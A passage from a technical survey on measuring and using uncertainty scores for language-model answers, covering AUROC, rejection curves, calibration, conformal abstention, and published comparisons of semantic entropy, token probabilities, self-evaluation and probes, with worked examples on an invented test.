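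Ilia and Aziz measured how much the grader matters by comparing human and automatic labels for the greedy answers of four small models. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the best of seven scores by human labels was the share of samples that did not contradict the greedy answer, with an AUROC of 0.82. Its average rank was 1.5 using labels from the graders that agreed best with people, but 6.0 using labels from graders of medium quality. With the worst graders' labels, the entropy over exact strings had an average rank of 1.3, although it ranked last by human labels.

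Across the experiments, the best scores usually lost the most. The formula for random errors predicts part of this. Selection also contributes, because each comparison had only 100 human labels, and a score that ranks first among seven on so few labels probably owes part of its lead to luck and would lose that part with other labels. But neither effect easily explains a fall from first place to sixth.

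Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing a favourable grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the grading method that most favoured each uncertainty score. The probability of an answer's least likely token ranked among the top three scores in 12.5% of the tests with their reference grading, but in 50% with the grader that most favoured it. For semantic entropy, the share rose from 12.5% to 33%.

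One recommendation is to calculate the AUROC separately with several graders, each a different combination of grading model and prompt, and then average the results. With a single grader, the standard deviation of the estimated performance was as high as 0.04. Using four graders roughly halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the graders share, so a human check is still necessary.

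About 100 hand-labelled answers are enough for a useful check of the grader. Besides the grader's error rate, the AUROC is worth calculating on these answers, once with the human labels and once with the grader's. Ilia and Aziz found that graders with similar accuracy could produce quite different rankings of the scores, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a grader is suitable.

### AUROC on an invented test

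Suppose a system has answered 1,000 questions and a reliable grader has labelled the greedy answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, greedy agreement takes only three values.

| Group | Greedy agreement | Questions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 500 | 470 | 30 | 94% |
| Middle | 0.8 | 300 | 195 | 105 | 65% |
| Low | 0.4 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| All | – | 1,000 | 715 | 285 | 71.5% |

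AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 715 × 285 = 203,775 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 470 × 255 + 195 × 150 = 149,100 of them. In another 42,075 pairs the two answers are in the same group, and each of these ties counts as half. The result is

AUROC = (149,100 + 42,075/2) / 203,775 = 0.835.

Ties are common with few samples, and the result depends on how they are counted. It would be 0.94 if all ties counted as successes and 0.73 if all counted as failures.

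AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the scores are realistic probabilities.

AUROC also doesn't show where the ranking errors occur. Another score could put 479 right answers and no wrong ones in a top group, and the remaining 521 answers in a single lower group, and its AUROC would also be 0.835. If an application that can't tolerate errors gave only the answers in the top group, it would give no wrong answers with this score and 30 with greedy agreement.

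### Accuracy after rejecting uncertain answers

Rejection accuracy is closer to what a user experiences. It is the accuracy on the questions the system answers when it declines the ones it is least confident about. The share of questions it answers is called the coverage. In the example, rejection accuracy is 94% at 50% coverage, 83% at 80% and 71.5% at 100%.

Farquhar and colleagues summarise the whole curve with the area under it, the AURAC. The area here is 0.887 if the system picks at random within a group. Random rejection would give 0.715, the model's overall accuracy. A perfect ranking would give 0.955, not 1, because the system must eventually answer the questions it gets wrong.

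The AURAC therefore depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the model. A model that is right 95% of the time has an AURAC of about 0.95 even with random scores, above the 0.887 in the example. AURAC values are comparable only between scores tested on the same answers.

The prediction-rejection ratio removes much of this dependence by measuring the improvement over random rejection as a share of the possible improvement:

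PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for ideal rejection − area for random rejection).

Over the whole curve, the example has a PRR of (0.887 − 0.715)/(0.955 − 0.715) = 0.72. With the 50% limit that Vashurin and colleagues use, it is 0.61, so PRR values with different limits are not comparable. The limited version leaves out the part of the curve where the system answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, or fewer, so it can miss errors that matter in a very cautious application.

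Unlike AUROC, PRR can use graded quality, such as a score from 0 to 1 for a summary, so it needs no cutoff between right and wrong, but any bias in the quality measure remains.

All of these areas average over many thresholds, but a working system uses only one. Once the application is known, it is more useful to report accuracy and coverage at the chosen threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

Choosing a threshold requires setting a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1, 4 or 20 points. The last three columns give the total score on the 1,000 questions for each penalty.

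| Groups answered | Coverage | Accuracy | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 4 | Wrong costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 50% | 94% | 440 | 350 | −130 |
| High and middle | 80% | 83% | 530 | 125 | −2,035 |
| All | 100% | 71.5% | 430 | −425 | −4,985 |

If the penalty for an error is 4 points, the system should answer only the questions in the high group. If the penalty is 1 point, it should also answer those in the middle group. If the penalty is 20 points, it should answer nothing, even though the score has a good AUROC.

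The general rule follows from the expected points for one answer. If the answer is right with probability q and a wrong answer costs c, the expected result is q − c(1 − q). This is positive when

q > c/(1 + c).

For c = 4, the break-even point is 80%, and the rule applies to each group separately. The middle group is right only 65% of the time, so answering it gains 195 points from right answers but loses 420 from wrong ones. Answering it therefore lowers the total score, even though the high and middle groups together have an accuracy of 83%.

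Abstaining may also deserve a penalty, for example if a person then has to answer the question. If each abstention loses 0.5 points and a wrong answer still loses 4, the break-even point falls to 70%. The middle group would still be just below it.

No threshold can remove the 30 errors in the high group without also removing its 470 right answers, because they all have the same score. More samples would separate some of these errors, those where the true agreement rate is below 1 but all ten samples happened to agree. To catch wrong answers that the model gives almost every time, the system needs other information, such as a search result or a different model's answer.

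### Why an agreement of 0.6 is not a 60% chance of being right

Greedy agreement estimates how often the model repeats an answer, which changes with the sampling temperature. In the Australian example, the displayed answer is "Sydney", which is wrong. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 roughly doubles the agreement without changing that answer, so the two agreement rates can't both be the probability that "Sydney" is correct.

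The same applies to probabilities calculated from tokens. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a patient assessment in which the phrases "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, so the model expresses their shared meaning with probability 0.60. After calibration on other cases, the probability that the patient's case is actually urgent might be 0.51. Estimating the second probability from the first requires data on actual outcomes.

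A confidence score is calibrated if, among all answers with confidence p, a share p is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, ignores the sign, and averages over the groups in proportion to their size. For the invented test, this gives

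0.5 × |1.0 − 0.94| + 0.3 × |0.8 − 0.65| + 0.2 × |0.4 − 0.25| = 0.105.

The raw agreement is overconfident in all three groups. Lamb and colleagues also found that confidence from groups of samples was poorly calibrated at fixed temperatures, and they stress that calibration and ranking are different properties. If every answer in the example had a confidence of 0.715, the calibration error would be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

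Errors within a group can also cancel out when calibration error is calculated. If confidence is too high for half the answers in a group and too low by the same amount for the other half, the group looks perfectly calibrated. The result depends on how many groups there are and where their boundaries are.

The Brier score reflects both properties without grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The raw agreement in the example scores 0.147, compared with 0.204 for a constant confidence of 0.715. Kuhn and colleagues avoided the Brier score because they would have needed the model's total probability for every phrasing of the right answer. Greedy agreement doesn't have this problem because it is a number between 0 and 1 for a single answer, which is either right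 or wrong.

### Calibrating on labelled answers

The simplest way to calibrate is to replace each agreement value with the share of answers at that value that were correct in a labelled set. In the example, 1.0 becomes 0.94, 0.8 becomes 0.65 and 0.4 becomes 0.25. This lowers the Brier score to 0.134. Each value needs enough labelled answers, and ten samples give 11 possible values, so combining neighbouring values helps.

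Platt scaling needs less data because it fits a curve with only two parameters:

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × score + B))).

A and B are the values that give the labels the highest probability. For the invented test, A is about 6.0 and B about −3.75. The curve maps the three agreement values to 0.90, 0.74 and 0.21, and the calibration error falls from 0.105 to 0.054. The curve also covers agreement values that don't occur in the test. For example, an agreement of 0.6 would correspond to a 46% chance of being right.

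The curve is convenient but not exact. Here it puts the middle group at 74%, when the true share is 65%. With an error penalty of 4, the decision stays the same because both figures are below the break-even point of 80%. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point would be 67%, and the curve would wrongly lead the system to answer questions in the middle group.

Platt scaling also works for scores with no natural scale, such as semantic entropy. Here A is negative because higher entropy means more uncertainty. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) uses Platt scaling to turn the entropy of samples into a probability of error. The correctness labels come from a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1.

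Neither calibration method improves the ranking much. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores, so the AUROC doesn't change. The 30 errors in the high group get a more realistic confidence of 0.90 or 0.94 instead of 1.0.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a guarantee that doesn't require a correct model of the probabilities. For abstention, one first sets a limit α on how often the system may show a wrong answer. With n labelled questions, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

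(number of wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold meets this condition, the system abstains on every question. Adding 1 counts the next question as a possible error, which guards against setting the threshold too low after a lucky result on a small labelled set.

With α = 5% in the invented test, the high group passes because 31/1,001 is 3.1%. Adding the middle group gives 136/1,001, or 13.6%, so the system answers only the questions in the high group. With α = 2%, it would answer none.

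The guarantee is that the system shows a wrong answer to the next question with a probability of at most α. This counts all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so the share of displayed answers that are wrong can be higher than α. In the example, where α is 5%, the system shows a wrong answer to 3% of all questions, but 6% of the displayed answers are wrong. A user who sees only the displayed answers will probably care more about the 6%.

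To limit the error rate among displayed answers, one can calculate an upper confidence bound on it. With 30 errors in 500 answers, the true error rate is below about 8% with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the threshold was fixed in advance, and it has to be adjusted if someone compares many thresholds and keeps the best.

The conformal guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The labelled questions and the future ones must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Drawing both at random from the same stream of questions satisfies this.
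- The model, prompt, temperature, number of samples and comparison tool must stay the same.
- The design of the score must not depend on the labelled set that determines the threshold.
- The labels must be right. If the grader accepts wrong answers, the limit applies to the errors it recognises, and the true rate can be higher.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all questions. A system could stay within 5% overall while showing wrong answers to 1% of geography questions and 20% of legal ones. Setting a separate threshold for each subject solves this if every subject has enough labelled questions. The method can't make a poor score useful. It can still meet the limit with one, but only by abstaining more often.

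### How many labelled questions are needed

The number of labelled questions needed depends on the decision. The next table shows how precise the results would be for different numbers of questions, assuming the proportions in the invented test stay the same.

| Labelled questions | Questions in the high group | 95% interval for its accuracy | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 84–98% | 0.042 |
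| 400 | 200 | 90–97% | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 92–96% | 0.013 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 93–95% | 0.007 |

If the break-even point is 80%, even 100 questions would be enough to justify answering in the high group. The middle group's interval would run from 47% to 79%, only just below the break-even point. A few hundred questions are a reasonable minimum for choosing a threshold, and 1,000 are better if the groups' accuracy is close to the break-even point.

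Stricter limits on the error rate require more labelled answers. If a group of n answers contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 labelled answers above the threshold, all of them correct. At 50% coverage, this means labelling about 600 questions.

Comparing two scores by AUROC is also difficult, because published differences are often as small as 0.01 or 0.02. Testing both scores on the same answers helps, because they then share much of the random variation. The standard check is to resample the questions many times and count how often the difference changes sign.

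The final results should come from different questions than those used to pick the settings. If someone tries five temperatures and four comparison rules and keeps the best of the 20 combinations, its AUROC on those questions will be too high. Farquhar and colleagues drew 400 questions for training and another 400 for testing from each dataset, although semantic entropy needed no training. For a system with a tuned score and a calibrated threshold, the cleanest approach is to split the questions into three parts, one for picking the settings, one for calibrating the threshold and one for the final test.

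### When the questions change

A threshold that works on trivia may fail on customers' questions. Suppose the new questions are harder, so that wrong answers are four times as common relative to right ones, but right and wrong answers are each spread over the three groups in the same proportions as before. The AUROC is still 0.835, but the high group now has 120 wrong answers for every 470 right ones, so its accuracy falls from 94% to 79.7%. With a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer, answering the questions in this group now loses points overall.

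The share of answers in each group can change too. If the new questions lead to longer answers, the natural language inference model may find more false disagreements, and the system will abstain too often. If the questions touch on popular misconceptions, more wrong answers will end up in the high-agreement group.

Methods that learn from labels are especially likely to perform worse on new datasets. Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict errors from the model's internal activations, and it performed worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Greedy agreement and semantic entropy don't need such training, so their rankings may be more reliable on new datasets. But a threshold or Platt curve for these scores is still fitted to labelled data and can go out of date.

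Calibration and ranking can respond differently, as in an experiment by Jenane and colleagues. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to state their own uncertainty, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and then tested both on GSM8K. One version learned from calibrated sample entropies and the other directly from right-or-wrong labels.

| Training signal | Calibration error, familiar datasets | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, GSM8K |
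|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated entropy | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.815 | 0.667 |
| Right-or-wrong labels | 0.157 | 0.333 | 0.834 | 0.669 |

Both versions became much worse at ranking the answers, by about the same amount. Calibration got far worse in one but improved in the other. The improvement comes from one model and one new dataset, so it is weak evidence that entropy-based training generally preserves calibration on new data. The results do show that low calibration error on new questions doesn't guarantee a good ranking, so both need checking.

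Without new labels, a system can still track how many questions fall into each group. A sudden drop in the number in the high group suggests that the questions, or the form of the answers, have changed. But if the model repeats more of its wrong answers across samples, the group sizes may stay the same while accuracy falls. Detecting this requires labelling a random sample of recent answers, including some from the high group.

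## How well the scores track correctness in published comparisons

In most published tests on short factual questions, agreement between samples separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85. The early papers found that semantic entropy was much better than the alternatives they tried. Later comparisons also tested the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which requires no sampling and often does as well or better.

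### The early results for semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. Their largest model, the 30-billion-parameter OPT, correctly answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It did better than entropy over exact strings, with or without length normalisation, and better than the average word overlap between samples. Its advantage grew with model size, and on CoQA it was clear only for the larger models.

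Semantic entropy also did much better than P(True), a method that Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022. P(True) asks the model to judge its own answer:

1. The model samples several answers to the question.
2. A new prompt lists these answers as brainstormed ideas, followed by the answer under test, and asks whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false.
3. The confidence is the probability that the model gives to "a" as the next token.

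The prompt also contains examples with the correct verdicts, so the method needs a few labelled questions. Kadavath and colleagues used 20 examples and a proprietary model with 52 billion parameters. Kuhn and colleagues had enough computing power for only ten examples and used the weaker OPT models, so their result is weak evidence of how well capable models judge their own answers.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets, for a total of 30 combinations. They used 400 test questions per dataset, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

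| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Trained probe | 0.687 |

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden states, the internal vectors the model computes as it processes text. Here the probe was a logistic regression that used the final hidden state to predict whether the model would answer correctly. It was trained on 400 questions with known answers, which is very few for vectors with thousands of entries, so a probe with more training data might have done better.

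Semantic entropy's mean AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) improved as the models got larger, and Farquhar and colleagues expected it might become more competitive with very capable models.

Two features of the test favoured semantic entropy. The models answered in full sentences, which hurts entropy over strings. They also had to answer from memory. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the supporting passages that come with some datasets because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge probably produce many arbitrary errors, the kind that sampling detects best.

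Neither paper's main comparison includes the probability of the displayed answer. Entropy over strings also uses token probabilities, but averages them over the samples.

### Where the answer's own probability does better

Vashurin and colleagues included two scores that use only the displayed answer: its sequence probability, −log p(g), and its perplexity, which here means −log p(g) divided by the number of tokens. They tested both the greedy answer and the most probable of the random samples. The table gives the mean PRR for Llama 3.1 8B on four question-answering datasets and on XSum, a dataset for summarising news articles in one sentence.

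| Score | Questions, most probable sample | Questions, greedy answer | Summaries, most probable sample | Summaries, greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.397 | 0.356 | 0.194 | 0.033 |
| Sequence probability | 0.395 | 0.409 | 0.464 | 0.328 |
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.381 | 0.458 | 0.369 |
| CoCoA (perplexity × disagreement) | 0.571 | 0.454 | 0.450 | 0.387 |

Perplexity's large lead over semantic entropy in the first column comes entirely from GSM8K and the multiple-choice test MMLU. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was ahead by 0.528 to 0.483, and on CoQA the two were about equal.

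The GSM8K result also seems to be a side effect of how the displayed answer was chosen. Long solutions have low total probabilities, so picking the most probable sample favours short ones, which may skip necessary steps. Only 26% of the solutions picked this way were right, compared with 55% of the greedy ones. A solution that stops early probably has a low average probability per token, and therefore a high perplexity. Perplexity had a PRR of 0.912 on the most probable samples but only 0.303 on the greedy solutions. With Falcon 3 7B, it reached 1.000, which means that no right answer was in the half with the highest perplexity.

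The greedy answer is the relevant case for most systems. The next table gives the PRR for greedy answers on each task, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. Greedy agreement here uses a sentence-similarity model instead of NLI.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Greedy agreement | Sequence probability | Perplexity | CoCoA (sequence probability × disagreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
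| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| CoQA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| MMLU | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Translation (two datasets) | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| XSum | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Greedy agreement did better than sequence probability on the two datasets with short free-form answers, but worse on MMLU. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the share of matching samples is just a noisy estimate of that letter's probability, which sequence probability gives directly.

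Both agreement scores did badly on XSum, where the quality measure is how well the article supports the summary. Two accurate summaries can pick different points from the article, so disagreement between summaries is not a sign of error. Token probabilities may work better because a summary that stays close to the article's wording is more predictable and more likely to be faithful.

### Why the early and later results differ

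Semantic entropy led by almost 0.1 in one study and came close to last in another. The table shows how the three studies differed.

| | Kuhn and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Vashurin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Base models up to 30 billion parameters | Chat models, 7 to 70 billion | Base models, 7 to 8 billion |
| Answers | A few words | One sentence | From one letter to a full solution |
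| Labels | Word overlap with the gold answer | GPT-4 | Accuracy or a model-based quality score |
| Measure | AUROC | AUROC | PRR, rejecting up to 50% |
| Displayed answer's probability | Not in the main comparison | Not in the main comparison | Included |

The missing baseline, the probability of a single answer, explains much of the apparent conflict. The early papers showed that entropy over meanings beats entropy over strings, and Vashurin and colleagues found the same. For Llama's greedy answers on the question-answering datasets, semantic entropy had a mean PRR of 0.356, while the two versions of string entropy had 0.310 and 0.309. The newer result is that the probability of a single answer can beat both kinds of entropy.

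The formula for semantic entropy also affects how well it tracks correctness. Vashurin and colleagues weighted each cluster by its share of the samples but didn't rescale the clusters' probabilities to sum to 1, so the score can stay above zero even when all samples mean the same thing. This probably hurts most on long outputs such as summaries, where any single string has a tiny probability.

The scores on TriviaQA support this explanation. U_deg, the average disagreement between all pairs of samples, had a mean PRR of 0.64, the same as greedy agreement, while semantic entropy had 0.56. Like semantic entropy, U_deg scores the whole question and ignores the displayed answer, so this cannot explain semantic entropy's lower score.

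The labels may have favored sequence probability. Santilli and colleagues found that some graders are biased against long answers, and sequence probability benefits from this bias. Vashurin and colleagues used a model-based quality score that could have the same bias, but they did not test for it.

Differences in training are a less convincing explanation. Chat training often makes token probabilities less reliable, so testing on base models might favor sequence probability. But the displayed answer's probability also did well in the more recent benchmarks, which used instruction-tuned models.

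### A test of four scores on one model

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of score on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. For stated confidence, the model gave a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. Sample agreement was the average similarity between all pairs of five samples, and CoCoA used ten samples. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions. The table gives AUROC.

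| Dataset | Stated confidence | Sample agreement | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 | – | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | – | 0.838 | 0.786 |

Sequence probability clearly outperformed sample agreement on both datasets where the two were compared. Adding ten samples to sequence probability in CoCoA raised AUROC by at most 0.014, and on GSM8K it lowered AUROC by 0.052.

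The scores were not all tested on the same answers, which makes sequence probability's lead on TriviaQA less certain. The model answered 51% of questions correctly in the sample-agreement test and 61% in the sequence-probability test. Differences in the answers or their grading can change AUROC even if the scores are equally good.

The model's stated confidence was far too high, averaging 98.8% on GSM8K, where the model was right 65% of the time, and 97.6% on SQuAD, where it was right 87% of the time. Stated confidence can't be used to rank answers well when nearly all of them get almost the same number.

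Hobelsberger and colleagues also measured what a user would gain from a threshold. They converted each CoCoA score into a confidence between 0 and 1 and kept only the answers above 0.8.

| Dataset | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy above the threshold | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79% | 91% | 33% |
| SQuAD | 89% | 96% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 87% | 53% |
| GSM8K | 68% | 89% | 39% |

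On TriviaQA, the error rate fell from 39% to 13%, but almost half of the questions went unanswered. The threshold of 0.8 doesn't transfer to other systems, because the conversion from raw score to confidence uses the lowest and nearly the highest uncertainty in each test set. The same raw score can therefore give different confidences on different datasets.

### A small test in which semantic entropy pointed the wrong way

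*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six ways of detecting errors in 600 answers. Four small instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each of TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and the science test ARC-Challenge. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

Self-evaluation, in which the model reasoned about its answer and rated each claim from 1 to 10, had the highest overall AUROC (0.688). Agreement among five samples reached 0.638. Semantic entropy was on average higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the score before reporting the results. The suggested reason is that small models repeat common misconceptions when they are wrong but phrase correct answers in varied ways.

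This result is a useful warning, but the test is too small and uneven to rank the methods. About 93% of the TruthfulQA answers were wrong, which leaves only three or four right answers per model. The best result, an AUROC of 0.915 for sample agreement, comes from one of these small sets. On ARC-Challenge, only five of 200 answers were graded wrong, and three of the four models apparently made no errors. The grading was probably too lenient, because such small models are unlikely to do that well.

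Combining the three datasets can also inflate the AUROC. Nearly all errors are in the two datasets other than ARC, so a score that only separated ARC questions from the rest would get a good overall AUROC. On Natural Questions alone, the AUROC of self-evaluation was only 0.555.

### The broadest recent benchmark

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. The main experiments used two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All sampling methods used the same five samples, drawn at temperature 1, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. The study excluded answers in which the model declined to respond.

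The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT with NLI compares the main answer with the samples, so it is similar to greedy agreement. Self-evaluation is a simple form of P(True) that asks the model whether its answer is true without showing it any samples. The "retrieval" column covers answers based on supplied documents, and the "multilingual" column covers multiple-choice reading questions in many languages.

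| Score | Question answering | Mathematics | Summaries | Retrieval | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
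| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy did worse here than in the early papers, although SelfCheckGPT got better results from the same five samples. The samples therefore contained useful information that the entropy calculation lost. On mathematics, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two Llama models. Clustering is the likely cause, because worked solutions rarely entail each other in full. Most samples would end up in separate clusters, and every question would look about equally uncertain. Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem.

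Clustering errors may also explain part of the poor result on question answering. Two of the eight datasets in that column are multiple-choice, and when the answers are option letters, they contain little meaning for an NLI model to compare. The comparison encoder described earlier might improve the result for free-form answers, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

Among the methods that need no training, self-evaluation was the best for question answering and mathematics, but it was barely better than guessing on the multilingual questions, where perplexity and sampling were much more reliable. A system that serves users in many languages should therefore be tested in those languages, even if self-evaluation works well in English.

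The probe in the last row also did much better than the one Farquhar and colleagues trained. This may be because it had more training data and used a better choice of hidden states, averaged over the whole answer. But Li and colleagues trained and tested it on questions from the same datasets. Farquhar and colleagues found that a trained probe got worse on unfamiliar datasets, so the table probably overstates how well Li and colleagues' probe would do on new kinds of questions.

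There are also signs of problems in the reported numbers:

- None of the more than 500 AUROC values in the main results is below 0.5, although dozens are only slightly above it. Chance alone should have put some of them below. The most likely explanation is that the code reverses any score that points the wrong way, which makes useless scores look slightly informative.
- For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and an entropy over strings have identical AUROC values in four of the eight kinds of task. Two different scores would hardly ever match so exactly, so this may be a copying error. It affects the perplexity figures for summaries and multilingual questions.

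Small differences in the table therefore mean little. The gap between semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT is more convincing, because it appears for all four models on question answering.

### Larger and newer models

None of these comparisons includes a current frontier model. Farquhar and colleagues tested 2023 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and tested GPT-4 only on biographies. Li and colleagues added some experiments with Llama 3.3 70B. The studies of more capable models described earlier were narrower. Bouchard and colleagues scored claims in long answers from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Müller and colleagues studied agreement on final answers to science and math problems, including with reasoning models.

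The ranking of sampling against self-evaluation seems the most likely to change as models improve. P(True) improved with model size in the 2024 experiments. In the 2026 benchmark, SelfCheckGPT was slightly ahead of self-evaluation on question answering for both Llama models, but self-evaluation led by 0.14 for Qwen3-8B and by 0.11 for Qwen3-14B. The model families also differ in training, so capability may not be the cause.

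Frontier models also get more questions right on older test sets such as TriviaQA, which dates from 2017. Their few remaining errors may differ in kind from those of a model that misses half the questions. A test on a frontier model needs harder questions, or far more of them, to produce enough errors for a reliable AUROC.

### Accuracy for the cost

The scores differ far more in cost than in accuracy. The table assumes ten samples for each method that needs them.

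| Score | Extra work for each question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability or perplexity | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few extra tokens | Text |
| Self-evaluation | One short call | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy probe | One small calculation | Hidden states |
| Greedy agreement | Ten more answers and 20 NLI runs | Text |
| Semantic entropy from counts | Ten more answers and 18 to 90 NLI runs | Text |
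| P(True) with samples | Ten more answers and one long call | Token probabilities |

When token probabilities are available, sampling is useful only to the extent that it improves on them. In the experiments of Vashurin and colleagues, multiplying sequence probability by the disagreement rate raised the mean PRR for question answering from 0.45 to 0.49. The gain was 0.07 on CoQA, 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.04 on TriviaQA, with a small loss on MMLU. The gains were even smaller with Llama 3.2 3B. Drawing ten samples is therefore hard to justify for routine questions, but it may be worthwhile when an error would be serious.

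When token probabilities are unavailable, the main alternative to sampling is the model's stated confidence, which takes almost no extra computation but usually tracks correctness less well. Generating several answers in one call can reduce the computation sampling needs. When Hobelsberger and colleagues replaced five separate calls with a single call, AUROC stayed the same on TriviaQA and fell from 0.758 to 0.739 on SQuAD.

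A semantic entropy probe moves the sampling to a training stage. Researchers sample answers to a set of training questions, calculate their semantic entropy, and train a small classifier to predict it from the hidden states of a single answer. Training doesn't require gold answers. If it uses 1,000 questions with ten samples each, it takes 10,000 samples, and the probe saves that many over the next 1,000 questions.

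The results for these probes vary between models, so a good result on one model doesn't show that the method will work on another. On question answering, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.81 is surprising because the semantic entropy that the probe was trained to predict reached only 0.63. A probe can beat its target if the target is noisy, since training averages out some of the noise. The hidden states may also contain other information about correctness that correlates with the entropy.

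For Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against the measured running time of each method. Methods that generate repeated answers consistently took the longest. They helped less on question answering than on reasoning and code, where they were more competitive.

Another option is to use a score that needs little computation for most questions and sample only for the risky ones. Cherif tried a version of this, using a classifier's predicted risk of error to choose the detection method. This cut average computation by a factor of about 1.7 compared with self-evaluation on every question, but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634. Part of the saving came from sending 40% of the questions to an unreliable NLI check. The classifier had also been trained on the benchmark's results, so it might do worse on new questions. Using the greedy answer's probability to decide when to sample seems more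 promising, but none of these studies tested it.

### Which rankings hold

The last table lists the main rankings and whether each study supports them.

| Ranking | Supported by | Contradicted by |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy above entropy over strings | Kuhn, Farquhar, Vashurin and their colleagues | Li and colleagues, all four models on question answering |
| Agreement above stated confidence | Hobelsberger and colleagues; Li and colleagues, 26 of 32 combinations of model and kind of task | Li and colleagues, the other six combinations |
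| Agreement above the displayed answer's probability | Vashurin and colleagues, most tests on short free-form answers | Hobelsberger and colleagues; Li and colleagues on question answering |
| Sampling above the model's judgement of its own answer | Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues; Li and colleagues for Llama | Li and colleagues for Qwen3; Cherif |
| Sampling above a probe trained on correctness | Farquhar and colleagues | Li and colleagues |

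The second ranking is the most dependable, since stated confidence tracked correctness less well than agreement in most direct comparisons. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, stated confidence beat SelfCheckGPT with NLI in only six of 32 combinations of model and task type. Three of the six were in scientific reasoning, where its largest lead was 0.11. Combining agreement with the answer's probability usually works better than using either alone, although there are exceptions on GSM8K and multiple-choice questions.

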